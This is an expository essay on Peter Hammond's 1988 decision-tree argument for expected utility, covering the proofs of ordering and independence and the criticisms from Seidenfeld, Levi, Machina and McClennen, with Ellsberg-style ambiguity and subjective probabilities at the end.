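# Hammond's decision-tree argument for expected utility

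## From decision trees to expected utility: Hammond's theorem of 1988

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk in economics and decision theory. Under the theory, every possible consequence has a numerical utility, and a rational person picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each consequence by its probability. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond gave an argument for the theory based on behaviour in decision trees, which are diagrams of problems in which one choice may follow another. He proved that anyone whose choices in such trees depend only on the available consequences, and who treats each later part of a tree as a problem in its own right, must rank all risky prospects in one consistent order and obey the independence axiom. With an added assumption of continuity, such a person maximizes expected utility.

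The independence axiom is a condition on preferences over lotteries, and the question is why a rational chooser should obey it. A lottery is a list of possible consequences with a known probability for each. Let p be €300 for certain, and let q be a lottery that pays €800 or nothing, each with probability 0.5. Someone whose utility is the square root of the amount in euros gives p an expected utility of √300, about 17.3, and gives q 0.5 × √800, about 14.1, so she prefers p. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences rank lotteries by expected utility in this way. In the now standard version, the preferences must be an ordering, meaning complete (she can compare any two lotteries) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). They must also be continuous in the probabilities and satisfy independence, which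 means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two she prefers.

Suppose the third lottery, r, is €100 for certain and makes up 60% of each mixture. Mixing it with p gives a ticket A that pays €300 with probability 0.4 and €100 with probability 0.6. Mixing it with q gives a ticket B that pays €800 with probability 0.2, nothing with probability 0.2 and €100 with probability 0.6. For the person with square-root utility, A is worth about 12.9 and B about 11.7. Because r adds 6 to both values, it cannot affect the comparison, so anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies independence. But this gives other people no reason to satisfy it. A person might well take the certain €300 over q and still prefer B to A, reasoning that once certainty is unavailable she may as well try for the large prize. Many people make much the same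 choices in a pair of problems that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

Hammond's answer turns on a tree such as this one:

```
                                      ┌── p: €300
             ┌── 0.4 ──► [choice] ────┤               ┌── 0.5 ──► €800
(chance) ────┤                        └── q: (chance) ┤
             │                                        └── 0.5 ──► €0
             └── 0.6 ──► r: €100
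```

Square brackets mark a decision node, where the chooser moves, and round brackets mark a chance node, where the next step is random with known probabilities. Every path ends in a consequence. A subtree is the part of the tree from a given node onward; here the subtree at the decision node is a choice between p and q. Hammond's full theorem also covers event nodes, whose branches have no given probabilities, but the argument for independence does not need them.

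### How Hammond came to the argument

Hammond's idea grew out of the economist Robert Strotz's 1956 study of consumers whose preferences change over time, so that they make a plan and later abandon it although nothing unforeseen has happened. Hammond told Mongin (2019, *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*) that he read Strotz's paper as a young researcher in Oxford. He was also looking for a better defence of transitivity than the money pump, the argument that someone with cyclic preferences will pay repeatedly to trade round the cycle. He thought that presentations of this argument typically left out the possibility that a person who grows poorer with each trade may pay less for the next.

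He found his alternative in Australia in 1974–75 and published it in 1977 for trees without risk. Much of economic theory treats a person as though she made a single choice of a plan for her whole life. Hammond showed that this simplification works in every finite tree only if her preferences over paths through the tree are consistent and transitive. In 1980, while travelling from a congress in Aix-en-Provence to a conference in Caen, he realized that applying the same idea to trees with chance nodes would yield the independence axiom. The approach got the name "consequentialist" a few years later.

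Hammond's 1988 paper opens with the hypothesis that "acts are valued by their consequences", which he calls almost unquestioned in modern decision theory. According to Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, Hammond thought much of the dispute over ordering and independence could end if people saw what the hypothesis implies for sequential choices.

### The premises

The theorem concerns what Hammond calls a behaviour norm, a rule that specifies the acceptable moves at every decision node of every tree. It may allow several moves at a node, as when the chooser is indifferent, but it must allow at least one. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, cites Kenneth Arrow's remark that nobody can abstain from a decision. Where doing nothing is possible, the tree includes it as a move.

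The norm must cover every finite tree that one can build from the given consequences, a premise Hammond calls the unrestricted domain. Hammond (1992) defends it in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* by arguing that a complete theory should be able to handle any problem that might arise, including entirely hypothetical ones. The proofs depend heavily on this premise because each uses a tree built specifically for it.

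The premise of subtree consistency requires the acceptable moves at a node to be the same whether its subtree is part of a larger tree or stands alone. If T(n) is the subtree of T that begins at node n, and β(T, n′) is the set of acceptable moves at node n′ in T, then β(T(n), n′) = β(T, n′) for every decision node n′ in T(n). Hammond regards this as nearly a tautology, because a person who has reached n faces only T(n), and whatever she does there is what she does in T(n). In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, he points out that the requirement is met even by a naive agent, who ignores the fact that her tastes will change. She does not carry out her plans, but at each node she still does what she would do if the tree began there.

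The remaining premise, Hammond's consequentialism, uses two sets of lotteries, both found by working backward through the tree. The feasible set F(T) contains every lottery that some plan in the tree can produce.

- At the end of a path, the set contains one member, the consequence that lies there.
- At a decision node, it is the union of the sets at the nodes that come next, because the chooser can move to any of them.
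- At a chance node, it contains every mixture that takes one lottery from each branch and weights it by the probability of that branch.

In the tree above, the set at the decision node is {p, q}. At the root, it is {0.4p + 0.6r, 0.4q + 0.6r}, whose members are tickets A and B. We construct the set of acceptable lotteries, Φ(T), in the same way, except that at each decision node we take the union only over the moves that the norm allows. If the norm allows only p at the decision node, Φ(T) contains only A.

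Hammond's consequentialism requires two trees with the same feasible set to have the same set of acceptable lotteries: if F(T) = F(T′), then Φ(T) = Φ(T′). McClennen (1990), in *Consequentialist constructions*, quotes Hammond's gloss that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour. So it makes no difference whether the chooser is offered A and B as two tickets on a table or as the two ways of going through the tree above. Hammond told Mongin that his argument relies on this axiom far more than on the other two. The axiom's content depends on what counts as a consequence. Hammond would include in the consequences anything that ought to matter to the decision, and he concedes that the axiom becomes a tautology if that list may grow without limit. It rules something out only if the domain of consequences is fixed.

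Writers use two of these names in different senses. Many later economists use "consequentialism" for separability, the condition that one judges the plans at a node only by what can still happen. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, for instance, someone whose preferences depend on what another player would have done at points that play never reached does not count as a consequentialist, unless the description of the consequences includes those unmade moves. Hammond's condition instead compares whole trees of different shapes. Hammond used "dynamic consistency" in 1988 for subtree consistency, whereas McClennen and many economists use it for plan consistency, which requires that the chooser later do what she planned at the start. The naive agent satisfies subtree consistency but not plan consistency. In his 2022 paper, Hammond himself applies the phrase to plans. Huntley and Troffaes (2011)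 show in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* that once plan consistency holds, McClennen's separability is equivalent to subtree consistency.

### Why the choices must form an ordering

Suppose someone has cyclic preferences. Between an apple and a banana she accepts only the apple, between a banana and a cherry only the banana, and between a cherry and an apple only the cherry. Offered all three, she must accept at least one; say it is the apple. In one decision tree, she can take the banana at once or move on to a later node, where she can choose the apple or the cherry. All three fruits are available in this tree, so by Hammond's consequentialism the apple must be an acceptable result here too. The norm must therefore allow her to move on and then take the apple. But the later node, standing alone, is a choice between an apple and a cherry,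 where she accepts only the cherry, so the norm violates subtree consistency. If she accepts the banana or the cherry from the three instead, a similar tree gives the same violation, with the later node offering that fruit and the one she accepts over it.

The general proof uses the same tree. Acceptable lotteries depend only on the feasible set, so C(F) can denote the lotteries that are acceptable when the feasible set is F. Given two lotteries x and y in F, the tree places them behind a later node n, and its root leads either to n or directly to any other member of F. The whole tree has feasible set F, and the subtree at n has feasible set {x, y}.

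Suppose x belongs to C(F). Since x can be reached only through n, the norm must allow the move to n and then the move to x. Subtree consistency implies that x is also acceptable when the subtree is treated as a separate tree, so x belongs to C({x, y}). Thus a lottery that is acceptable in a large set is also acceptable in a choice between it and any one other lottery in the set.

Suppose also that y belongs to C({x, y}). The norm allows the move to n because x is acceptable in F. By subtree consistency, it must also allow y at n. Every move on the route to y is therefore acceptable, so y belongs to C(F).

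Now call x at least as good as y when x belongs to C({x, y}). This relation is complete because at least one lottery in any pair is acceptable under the norm. (The choices alone do not determine whether two acceptable lotteries are equally good or merely not comparable.) For transitivity, suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. Some member of {x, y, z} is acceptable. If z is, then so is y, by the second result, since y is acceptable against z. If y is, then so is x, for the same reason. So x is always acceptable in the set of three, and by the first result it is acceptable against z alone. The two results also show that C(F) consists of exactly those lotteries in F that are at least as good as every other member, so the chooser behaves as if maximizing an ordering, although none of the premises is about preferences.

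### Why the ordering must satisfy independence

Suppose the chooser in the tree with p, q and r would accept only p, the €300, if offered p and q directly. By subtree consistency, she also accepts only p at the decision node inside the tree. Working backward from that node gives {A} as the acceptable set for the whole tree. The tree's feasible set is {A, B}, the same as in a plain choice between ticket A and ticket B. By Hammond's consequentialism, she must therefore accept only A in the plain choice too, so her preference for p over q commits her to preferring A to B.

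Nothing depends on the particular numbers. Let a tree lead with probability α to a choice between p and q, and otherwise to r, where α is greater than 0 and less than 1. The feasible set is {αp + (1 − α)r, αq + (1 − α)r}. The first mixture is acceptable exactly when p is acceptable at the later node, and by subtree consistency that happens exactly when p is at least as good as q. Hence

αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r if and only if p is at least as good as q,

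which is the independence axiom.

Consider again the person who prefers p to q and yet B to A. Which of Hammond's premises she violates depends on what she does at the decision node. If she takes p, she ends up with A in the tree, although she would choose B if offered the same two lotteries directly. The structure of the problem then affects her choice, which violates Hammond's consequentialism. If she takes q, she does inside the larger tree what she would refuse to do if the subtree were the whole problem, which violates subtree consistency. She may think one of these violations reasonable, and Hammond's critics have defended both the preferences and ways of acting on them, but in a theory that covers every tree she cannot keep her preferences and both premises.

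### The converse, and what continuity adds

The three premises imply nothing beyond ordering and independence. Given any ordering that satisfies independence, one can define a norm that meets all three premises. At each decision node, the norm allows any move that keeps at least one of the best feasible lotteries within reach. It depends only on the subtree ahead, so it is consistent in subtrees. Working backward through the tree shows that it always ends in the best feasible lotteries. This argument uses independence at chance nodes, where a mixture is best exactly when each of its parts is best on its own branch, because improving one part while the others stay fixed always improves the whole.

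The premises do not yet imply expected utility. Hammond gives an example with three consequences, which we can think of as full recovery from an illness, partial recovery and no recovery. The chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher probability of full recovery, and considers the probability of partial recovery only to break ties. This ordering is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary. It satisfies independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks every difference between their probabilities by the same factor and reverses none.

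Yet no utility function can represent it. For each probability t of full recovery below 1, a lottery that puts all the remaining probability on partial recovery is better than one that puts it on no recovery. A utility function would have to assign the better lottery a higher number, leaving a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different values of t cannot overlap, since every lottery with a higher t is better than every lottery with a lower one. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more values of t than fractions.

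Hammond excludes such orderings with a premise about small changes in the odds. It applies to a sequence of trees that differ only in the probabilities at their chance nodes, where these probabilities approach those of a limiting tree in which all of them are positive. If a move is acceptable in every tree from some point in the sequence on, it must be acceptable in the limiting tree. The lexicographic chooser violates this premise when one treatment brings full recovery with probability 0.5 + 1/m and otherwise none, while another brings full or partial recovery with probability 0.5 each. She takes the first treatment however large m becomes, but in the limit, where both give full recovery the same probability, she accepts only the second.

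With continuity added, I. N. Herstein and John Milnor's 1953 theorem completes the argument. It shows that there is a function v on consequences such that the chooser ranks lotteries by expected utility, which for a lottery p is the sum of p(y)v(y) over all consequences y. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

### Branches with probability zero

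All of this assumes that every branch at a chance node has a positive probability. Hammond prunes zero-probability branches from his trees, and so calls the domain of his theorem only "almost" unrestricted. He holds that without the pruning, the premises would make the chooser indifferent between all lotteries. If the tree above instead led to the choice between p and q with probability 0 and to r with probability 1, every plan would yield r. If a plan is acceptable whenever its lottery is, then the plan to take p and the plan to take q are both acceptable, and by subtree consistency both p and q are acceptable when the choice between them stands alone. Since p and q could be any lotteries, no lottery would be better than any other. The pruning matters little for a single person, but Hammond notes that it is a real restriction in game theory, where testing an equilibrium requires considering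 how players would respond to a deviation that has probability zero. For that purpose he later replaced the zeros with infinitely small positive probabilities.

The collapse into indifference depends on the clause "a plan is acceptable whenever its lottery is", which Hammond's formal definition does not contain. Huntley and Troffaes noticed that his prose and his formal definition differ while extending his results to rules of choice that need neither probabilities nor utilities. Hammond explains consequentialism in prose as valuing decisions by the prospects they lead to, which implies that two plans with the same prospect are both acceptable or both unacceptable, but his mathematical definition compares only sets of prospects. Suppose two plans in a tree produce the same lottery x, and x is acceptable. A norm that permits only one of the plans satisfies the definition, and so does a norm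 that permits both. Similarly, someone who maximizes expected utility, and who would pick the better of p and q even on a branch of probability zero, satisfies the formal definition without being indifferent to everything.

This difficulty does not affect the proofs of ordering and independence, which use only Hammond's weaker, formal definition. Under that definition, however, several behaviour norms can share the same ranking of prospects but differ in the plans they allow. Under Huntley and Troffaes's stronger definition, each admissible ranking determines exactly one behaviour norm.

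## The objections of Seidenfeld, Machina and McClennen, and Hammond's replies

Two decision trees reproduce Allais's famous choices. Each begins with an 11% chance of reaching a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. With the remaining 89% chance, the agent receives $1 million in one tree (the rich tree) and nothing in the other (the poor tree).

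```
                                      ┌── $1 million
             ┌── 0.11 ──► [choice] ───┤               ┌── 10/11 ──► $5 million
(chance) ────┤                        └── (chance) ───┤
             │                                        └── 1/11 ───► nothing
             └── 0.89 ──► $1 million (rich tree) or nothing (poor tree)
```

In the rich tree, the plan to take the million gives $1 million for certain, and the plan to gamble gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the poor tree, the first plan gives an 11% chance of $1 million and the second gives a 10% chance of $5 million. When people are offered these lotteries as tickets, many choose the certain million from the first pair and the 10% chance of $5 million from the second. To get the same lotteries in the trees, they would have to take the million in the rich tree and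 gamble in the poor one. But the subtrees at the two decision nodes are identical, so this violates subtree consistency. If they make the same move in both trees, in one tree they end up with a lottery they would have refused as a ticket, which violates Hammond's consequentialism.

Hammond told Mongin that theories without independence may describe how a large majority chooses among Allais's lotteries. But he adds a suggestion by the statistician Leonard Savage that such choices may be mistakes, like paying too much extra for a car with a radio. Hammond's critics think some violations of his premises are rational, though they disagree about which premise to give up.

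### Foresight and its price

Someone with the usual Allais preferences may enter the poor tree planning to gamble, and then take the million when she reaches the decision node. Rabinowicz (1995) explains in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet* that she can avoid this inconsistency by taking her own future behaviour into account when she plans. Economists call this sophisticated choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she will take the million, so she never plans to gamble.

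Her foresight can cost her money. Suppose that at the start of the poor tree someone offers, for $1,000, to remove the option of taking $1 million from her later choice. Without the deal she expects an 11% chance of $1 million. With it she gets a 10% chance of $5 million, which she prefers even after the fee, so she pays. If she had refused the deal and gambled anyway, she would have been $1,000 richer whatever happened. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, constructs a similar case, in which a sophisticated chooser passes over a plan that would have paid a little more in every event. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice*, criticizes Hammond's own argument and holds that a related one, based on sure losses, would achieve his aims better. For philosophers who deny that such losses show irrationality, Steele turns to an argument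 that does not depend on losing money.

### Seidenfeld's example and Levi's alternative

That argument comes from the philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld, who tried to show in *Decision Theory without "Independence" or without "Ordering"* (1988) that even a sophisticated chooser is incoherent if she has an ordering but violates independence. In a version of his example with simple numbers, a woman is indifferent between a risky lottery L and $5 for certain, and between another lottery M and $5, but she values an even chance of L or M at $6. This violates independence, which implies that replacing both L and M with $5 would make the mixture no better or worse.

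An agent values options L and M at $5 each, but values a coin toss between them at $6. She can take $5.50 now or toss a coin. After heads she will have a choice between L and $4, and after tails between M and $4. She predicts that she would choose L or M, so she tosses. If L and M are each replaced with $5 at the later nodes, she would take the $5 after either result. Tossing is then worth only $5, so she takes the $5.50 instead. Her first choice has reversed, even though she considers each replacement exactly as good as the option it replaced.

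Given continuity, an example of this kind applies to anyone who has an ordering but violates independence. Herstein and Milnor's theorem derives expected utility from an ordering, continuity, and independence for pairs of indifferent lotteries alone. Such a person must therefore be indifferent between some two lotteries but not between their mixtures with a third.

Seidenfeld preferred to give up ordering, as the philosopher Isaac Levi had proposed. Levi allows a chooser to have a set of probability functions instead of just one. Under his rule of E-admissibility, an option is acceptable if it maximizes expected utility under at least one function in the set. Suppose a chooser considers every probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.7 permissible, and her utility is proportional to money. One ticket pays €10 if it rains, and another pays €10 if it stays dry. Both are E-admissible, and adding a cent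 to either prize does not change that. She is therefore not indifferent between them, although she may choose either.

For this chooser, two options are equally good only if they have the same expected utility under every function in her set. Each function on its own gives preferences that satisfy independence, so replacing an option at a later node with an equally good one does not change any plan's expected utility under any function. The same first moves remain acceptable, so she never faces the reversal in Seidenfeld's example.

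*Economics and Philosophy* published two comments with Seidenfeld's article. According to the *Editors' Note*, the philosopher Edward McClennen would rather give up independence than ordering, while Hammond (1988), in *Orderly Decision Theory*, opposed any weakening of expected utility theory. McClennen objected that Seidenfeld's example begs the question. Someone who rejects independence already denies that replacing part of a lottery with something equally good always leaves the whole lottery equally good, and Seidenfeld had assumed much the same about parts of a decision tree. In his rejoinder, Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of this assumption.

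In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Rabinowicz continued a dispute with Seidenfeld over whether that proof is valid, which Rabinowicz had denied in 1995. Much of the dispute depends on how stable preferences must be over time. If a person's present preferences between bets that take effect only at a later node must match her preferences once she reaches it, then violations of independence do lead to incoherence. But someone with the Allais preferences does not meet this requirement, because she prefers the gamble at the start of the poor tree and the million at the decision node. To persuade her, Seidenfeld would need a reason for stability that does not rely on independence.

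Hammond's premises also rule out Levi's theory. Suppose the woman with the rain tickets can also have €4 for certain. In a direct choice among all three options she must refuse the €4, because at every probability of rain at least one ticket is worth €5 or more. In a tree, she can take the dry-weather ticket at once or move on to a choice between the rain ticket and the €4. She may move on, because the rain ticket is acceptable. At the later node the €4 is acceptable too, since it beats the rain ticket whenever the probability of rain is below 0.4. She may therefore end up with the €4 that she would have refused in the direct choice, which violates Hammond's consequentialism.

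Levi denies that this is a fault. He points out that in a tree with two stages, the options at the first stage are only the moves available there, and the sure consequence of a move may be that one faces another choice. He therefore objects to Hammond that a plan for both stages is not an option at the outset. The woman can predict her later choice but cannot make it yet. She may judge every act by its consequences and still treat the tree and the direct choice as different problems. Huntley and Troffaes note that the two ways of posing a problem are equivalent for people who maximize expected utility but may not be for others.

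Levi has a strong objection to Hammond's claim that the shape of the tree cannot matter, but people he would not want to help can use it too. The sophisticated Allais chooser can say that the gamble was never available to her at the start of the poor tree, because she knew she would not take it. Anyone who accepts Levi's point and still wants to defend independence therefore needs another argument, such as Seidenfeld's.

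### Machina's mother and the risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends people who make different moves in identical subtrees. In his terms, Hammond "snips" the subtree from the rest of the tree and discards whatever might have happened elsewhere. Machina thinks this is a mistake for anyone whose preferences violate independence. A risk she has already run may still affect what she wants, just as the lunch she has eaten may affect what she wants for dinner.

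This gives a rule for later choices. Suppose she had probability α of reaching a node and would have received r otherwise. If she reaches it, she prefers p to q there exactly when she preferred αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r at the start. So at the decision node she takes the million in the rich tree, where r is $1 million, and gambles in the poor tree, where r is nothing. She always does what she planned, so she has no reason to pay $1,000 to restrict her later choice.

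Machina's best-known example adapts a case that the economist Peter Diamond used in 1967. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either directly. This preference violates independence, which implies that an even chance of two equally good results is exactly as good as either result. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance.

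After the toss, she can give Abigail the treat or toss the coin again. If this were the whole problem, she would toss again. Here she gives Abigail the treat, which violates subtree consistency. If she obeyed it, she would have to grant Benjamin's request for another toss, and then the same request from whichever child lost next, for as long as another toss was possible.

Her refusal to toss again seems plainly reasonable. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson explain that if she tosses again whenever Benjamin loses the first time, his overall chance of getting the treat is three quarters and Abigail's is one quarter. The second toss would be fair only if the first had not taken place.

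### What belongs in the consequences

Hammond would describe the mother's problem differently. He told Mongin that if equity matters in itself, each consequence should include some measure of it, an idea he also finds in the philosopher John Broome's work and in Machina's article. The mother then distinguishes "Abigail gets the treat after winning a fair toss" from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her", and she prefers the first. Giving Abigail the treat after the toss brings about the first consequence, but if the later choice stood alone, giving her the treat would bring about the second. The two problems no longer have the same consequences, so subtree consistency does not require the same move in both.

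The worry is that one could excuse any behaviour in this way. Take someone who would be tormented if she turned down a certain million and won nothing. Let her utility be 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million, 1.2 for $5 million and −2 for "nothing, after turning down a certain million". Choosing among tickets, she prefers the certain million, with expected utility 1, to the alternative, with 0.99. She also prefers the 10% chance of $5 million, with 0.12, to the 11% chance of $1 million, with 0.11. In both trees she takes the million at the decision node, where the gamble's expected utility is about 0.91. She makes the usual Allais choices among tickets, yet maximizes expected utility throughout and violates none of Hammond's premises. The poor tree is no longer equivalent to the second pair of tickets, because only the tree offers her a certain million that she could regret turning down.

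Hammond wants the debate to be about what counts as a consequence. The economist Amartya Sen had argued that however broadly one describes consequences, they may leave out something that matters to the rightness of an act. Hammond answers that one can always add whatever is missing. For the mother this seems right, since she has reason to care about a fair procedure. But for the Allais choices, the dispute becomes one about whether fear of regret is a legitimate concern. If it is, the choices are consistent with the theorem, so the argument that they are irrational depends on judging that it isn't, and the theorem does not supply that judgement.

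Enlarging the consequences lets Hammond keep his premises in the mother's case, but it also makes the premise of an unrestricted domain harder to defend. His proofs assume that any consequence can stand at the end of any path. They therefore need trees in which Abigail receives, for certain and without any toss, the consequence of having won a fair toss. Hammond allows trees that are entirely hypothetical, but this one describes something impossible, and it is unclear what the mother would be choosing in it. The more of a tree's history one writes into the consequences, the more such trees the proofs require.

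### McClennen and resolute choice

McClennen splits the argument for independence into three conditions on plans. Plan consistency requires the chooser to do later what she planned, separability requires her to judge plans only by what can still happen, and plan reduction requires her to rank plans at the start as she would rank the lotteries they produce.

Someone with the usual Allais preferences cannot satisfy plan reduction, separability and plan consistency together in the poor tree. Under plan reduction, she plans to gamble because she would choose the 10% ticket. Under separability, she prefers the million when she reaches the decision node, but plan consistency requires her to gamble anyway. Different kinds of chooser give up different conditions.

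| Chooser | At the start of the poor tree | At the decision node | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to gamble | Takes the million | Plan consistency |
| Sophisticated | Expects to take the million, and would pay to remove it | Takes the million | Plan reduction |
| Resolute | Plans to gamble | Gambles | Separability |

McClennen rejects separability. Someone who thinks that the parts of a lottery can affect each other's value has no obvious reason to stop thinking so when the parts come one after the other. If she does stop, she does worse by her own standards, because she either abandons her plans or gives something up to protect them. McClennen recommends resolute choice, in which she picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it. He describes this as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves".

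The difficulty is explaining why she should gamble as planned once she reaches the decision node. The 89% chance of nothing has not come up, and she can now have a million dollars, which she would take in any other setting. People who keep such plans may well do better on the whole, but she has already avoided the $1,000 fee, and taking the million would not make her pay it. The advantages of being resolute explain why she would want, at the start, to be someone who gambles later, but they do not obviously give her a reason to gamble when the time comes.

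Jaffray also asks whether a person's successive selves would cooperate. He observes that sophisticated choice is the standard solution in game theory for players who do not cooperate, and that successive selves might be such players. He also notes that these selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. This makes cooperation easier than among strangers, but a later self with different preferences may still see no benefit in cooperating.

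One reply is that adopting a plan may change what she wants. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz proposes "wise choice", which combines foresight with this possibility. A wise chooser gambles in the poor tree only if she can foresee that she will want to once she has planned to. This removes the conflict only for people whose preferences do adjust.

Bradley and Stefánsson offer a more specific reason, for cases of fairness. Suppose an official can give a good to Robert, or toss a coin between Barbara and Grace, in which case the winner would get slightly less value from it. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. Once the coin has landed, she might seem to do better by giving the good to Robert, who would get its full value. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the fair chance benefited both women, including the loser, and that ignoring the result would destroy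 this benefit, so the official has a reason at the later node to do what she planned. This is a good reason, but it does not carry over easily to the poor tree, where nobody loses a fair chance if the chooser takes the million.

Someone who satisfies separability and plan consistency can solve a tree backward, settling each later choice before turning to earlier ones. A resolute chooser who violates separability also faces a practical problem, because she must in general compare whole plans, and ten later decision nodes with two moves each can produce 1,024 of them. Jaffray tries to keep most of the convenience of working backward. He assigns various sets of positive weights to the possible events and finds, for each set, the plan with the highest weighted payoff, which is easy because weighted sums can be solved backward. These plans are undominated, meaning that no other plan does at least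 as well in every event and better in some. Together they form a smaller tree, and the chooser's successive selves choose only within it.

How well this works depends on how much the selves cooperate. If each self promises only that her moves will belong to some undominated plan, the person never falls victim to a money pump and never pays to avoid information. But the moves may come from different plans, and Jaffray gives an example in which they combine into a dominated one. To prevent this, he has the selves work backward through the tree and choose only among complete undominated plans, which they compare by their real preferences. In a more realistic version, each self accepts a plan only if it is at most a fixed amount worse than the best one she could secure, and sometimes no plan is acceptable to them all. Jaffray thus shows that resolute choice need not be impossibly complicated,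 but he assumes the willingness to cooperate that McClennen has to justify.

### Hammond's worries about history

Hammond thinks that a resolution has no force of its own once a person reaches the later node. He wrote in 1992 that if a past resolution does matter, it belongs in the consequences, along with whether she honoured it. Looking back on the dispute in his interview with Mongin, he interpreted both Machina and McClennen as treating subtrees as different from complete trees, and he gave two reasons for concern.

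Hammond sees no reason why the past could matter in trees with chance nodes but not in trees without them. If it can matter in both, his argument for ordering fails too. Someone with cyclic preferences over an apple, a banana and a cherry could plan to get the apple and resolutely take it at a later node, even though she would take the cherry if that choice stood alone. She could also escape a money pump by deciding at the start how far to trade and then stopping there. Hammond remarks that this may not trouble Machina or McClennen, who simply assume an ordering. But it should trouble them somewhat, because their defence of people who violate independence works just as well for people with cyclic preferences. To accept the first group and reject the second, they need an argument for ordering that still works when people can choose resolutely.

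He also worries that a chooser would always have to ask what came before the tree in front of her. Machina's rule requires her to know the probability and payoff of every branch she might have taken but did not. Since any decision is a late node in the tree of a whole life, she would need to know about risks she ran years ago. Two people with the same preferences, prospects and options might rightly choose differently because one of them had once come close to winning a fortune.

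Machina and McClennen could answer that only some of the past matters, such as the toss Benjamin lost or a plan someone seriously adopted. They would then have to say which parts matter and why, much as Hammond has to say what belongs in the consequences. Hammond concedes that a fuller theory might take past resolutions into account, but suspects that it would also need a richer set of consequences, including those of keeping or breaking a resolution.

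## Ambiguity aversion and imprecise probabilities since the 1990s

Allais stated every probability in his lotteries, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in which some probabilities are unknown. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A ticket pays $100 if it matches the color of a ball drawn from the urn. Ellsberg argued that a reasonable person may prefer a ticket on red to a ticket on black, but prefer a ticket on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". In each pair she takes the ticket whose chance of winning she knows. This is ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known probabilities over otherwise similar bets with unknown ones. No single probability function fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the reverse.

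In a widely used model that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, the chooser has a set of probability functions and maximizes her lowest expected payoff across the set. Suppose her set contains every function on which red has probability 1/3, so that black may have any probability from 0 to 2/3. A ticket on red is then worth $33.33 to her, and a ticket on black is worth nothing, because there may be no black balls. A ticket on "red or yellow" is worth $33.33, because there may be no yellow balls. A ticket on "black or yellow" is worth $66.67 whatever the proportion of black to yellow.

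### Event nodes and the sure-thing principle

Hammond represents such a draw by an event node, which he called a "natural node" in 1988. Here curly brackets mark one:

```
             ┌── not yellow ──► [choice] ───┬── ticket on red
{event} ─────┤                              └── ticket on black
             └── yellow ──► $100 (the $100 tree) or nothing (the $0 tree)
```

Working backward through an event node is like working backward through a chance node, except that there are no weights for combining the branches. A plan produces a prospect, which is a list of what the chooser receives in each event. In the $100 tree, the plan to take black gives the same prospect as the ticket on "black or yellow", and the plan to take red gives the same prospect as the ticket on "red or yellow". In the $0 tree, the two plans give the same prospects as the tickets on black alone and red alone.

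The subtrees at the two decision nodes are identical, so subtree consistency requires the same moves in both. Hammond's consequentialism requires her to end up, in each tree, with a prospect she would accept as a ticket. If she prefers red to black, she must therefore prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". The general argument repeats the proof of independence with an event node in place of the chance node. Let (p, r) be the prospect that gives p if event E occurs and r otherwise. Then

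(p, r) is at least as good as (q, r) if and only if p is at least as good as q given E.

Since r does not appear on the right-hand side, it cannot affect the comparison. This is Hammond's form of the sure-thing principle, Leonard Savage's condition that if two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them.

The person who maximizes her lowest expected payoff violates it. Suppose she learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every function in her set by Bayes's rule. Her probability for red now ranges from 1/3, if there were no yellow balls, to 1, if there were no black ones. A bet on red is now worth $33.33 to her and a bet on black nothing, so she takes red in both trees. In the $100 tree she had planned to take black. Taking red instead leaves her with "red or yellow", which she would have refused as a ticket. She also violates independence.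 A ticket on black and a ticket on yellow are each worth nothing to her, but a fair coin toss between them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so she values the toss at $33.33.

### Subjective probabilities and the 2022 restatement

Hammond's premises exclude the Ellsberg choices, but they do not yet give the chooser probabilities for black and yellow. Hammond's 2022 paper adds three assumptions. Two of them are continuity and the requirement that she strictly rank at least three consequences in every state of the world. Given these two, there is a function v(s, y), the value to her of consequence y in state s, such that she ranks prospects by adding up their expected values across the states.

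This function does not separate probability from utility. If the prize adds twice as much value when the ball is yellow as when it is black, she may think yellow twice as probable, or she may have twice as much use for money when the ball is yellow. The remaining assumption, state independence, rules out the second explanation by requiring her to rank lotteries the same way in every state. (Hammond's generalized version allows the available consequences to differ between states, as they do when one state is a fatal accident.) In each state, v then equals a common utility function times a positive weight, plus a constant. Her probability for a state is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. If the $100 adds 3 units of value when the ball is red, 2 when it is black and 4 when it is yellow, her probabilities are 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9, as if the urn held 20 black balls and 40 yellow.

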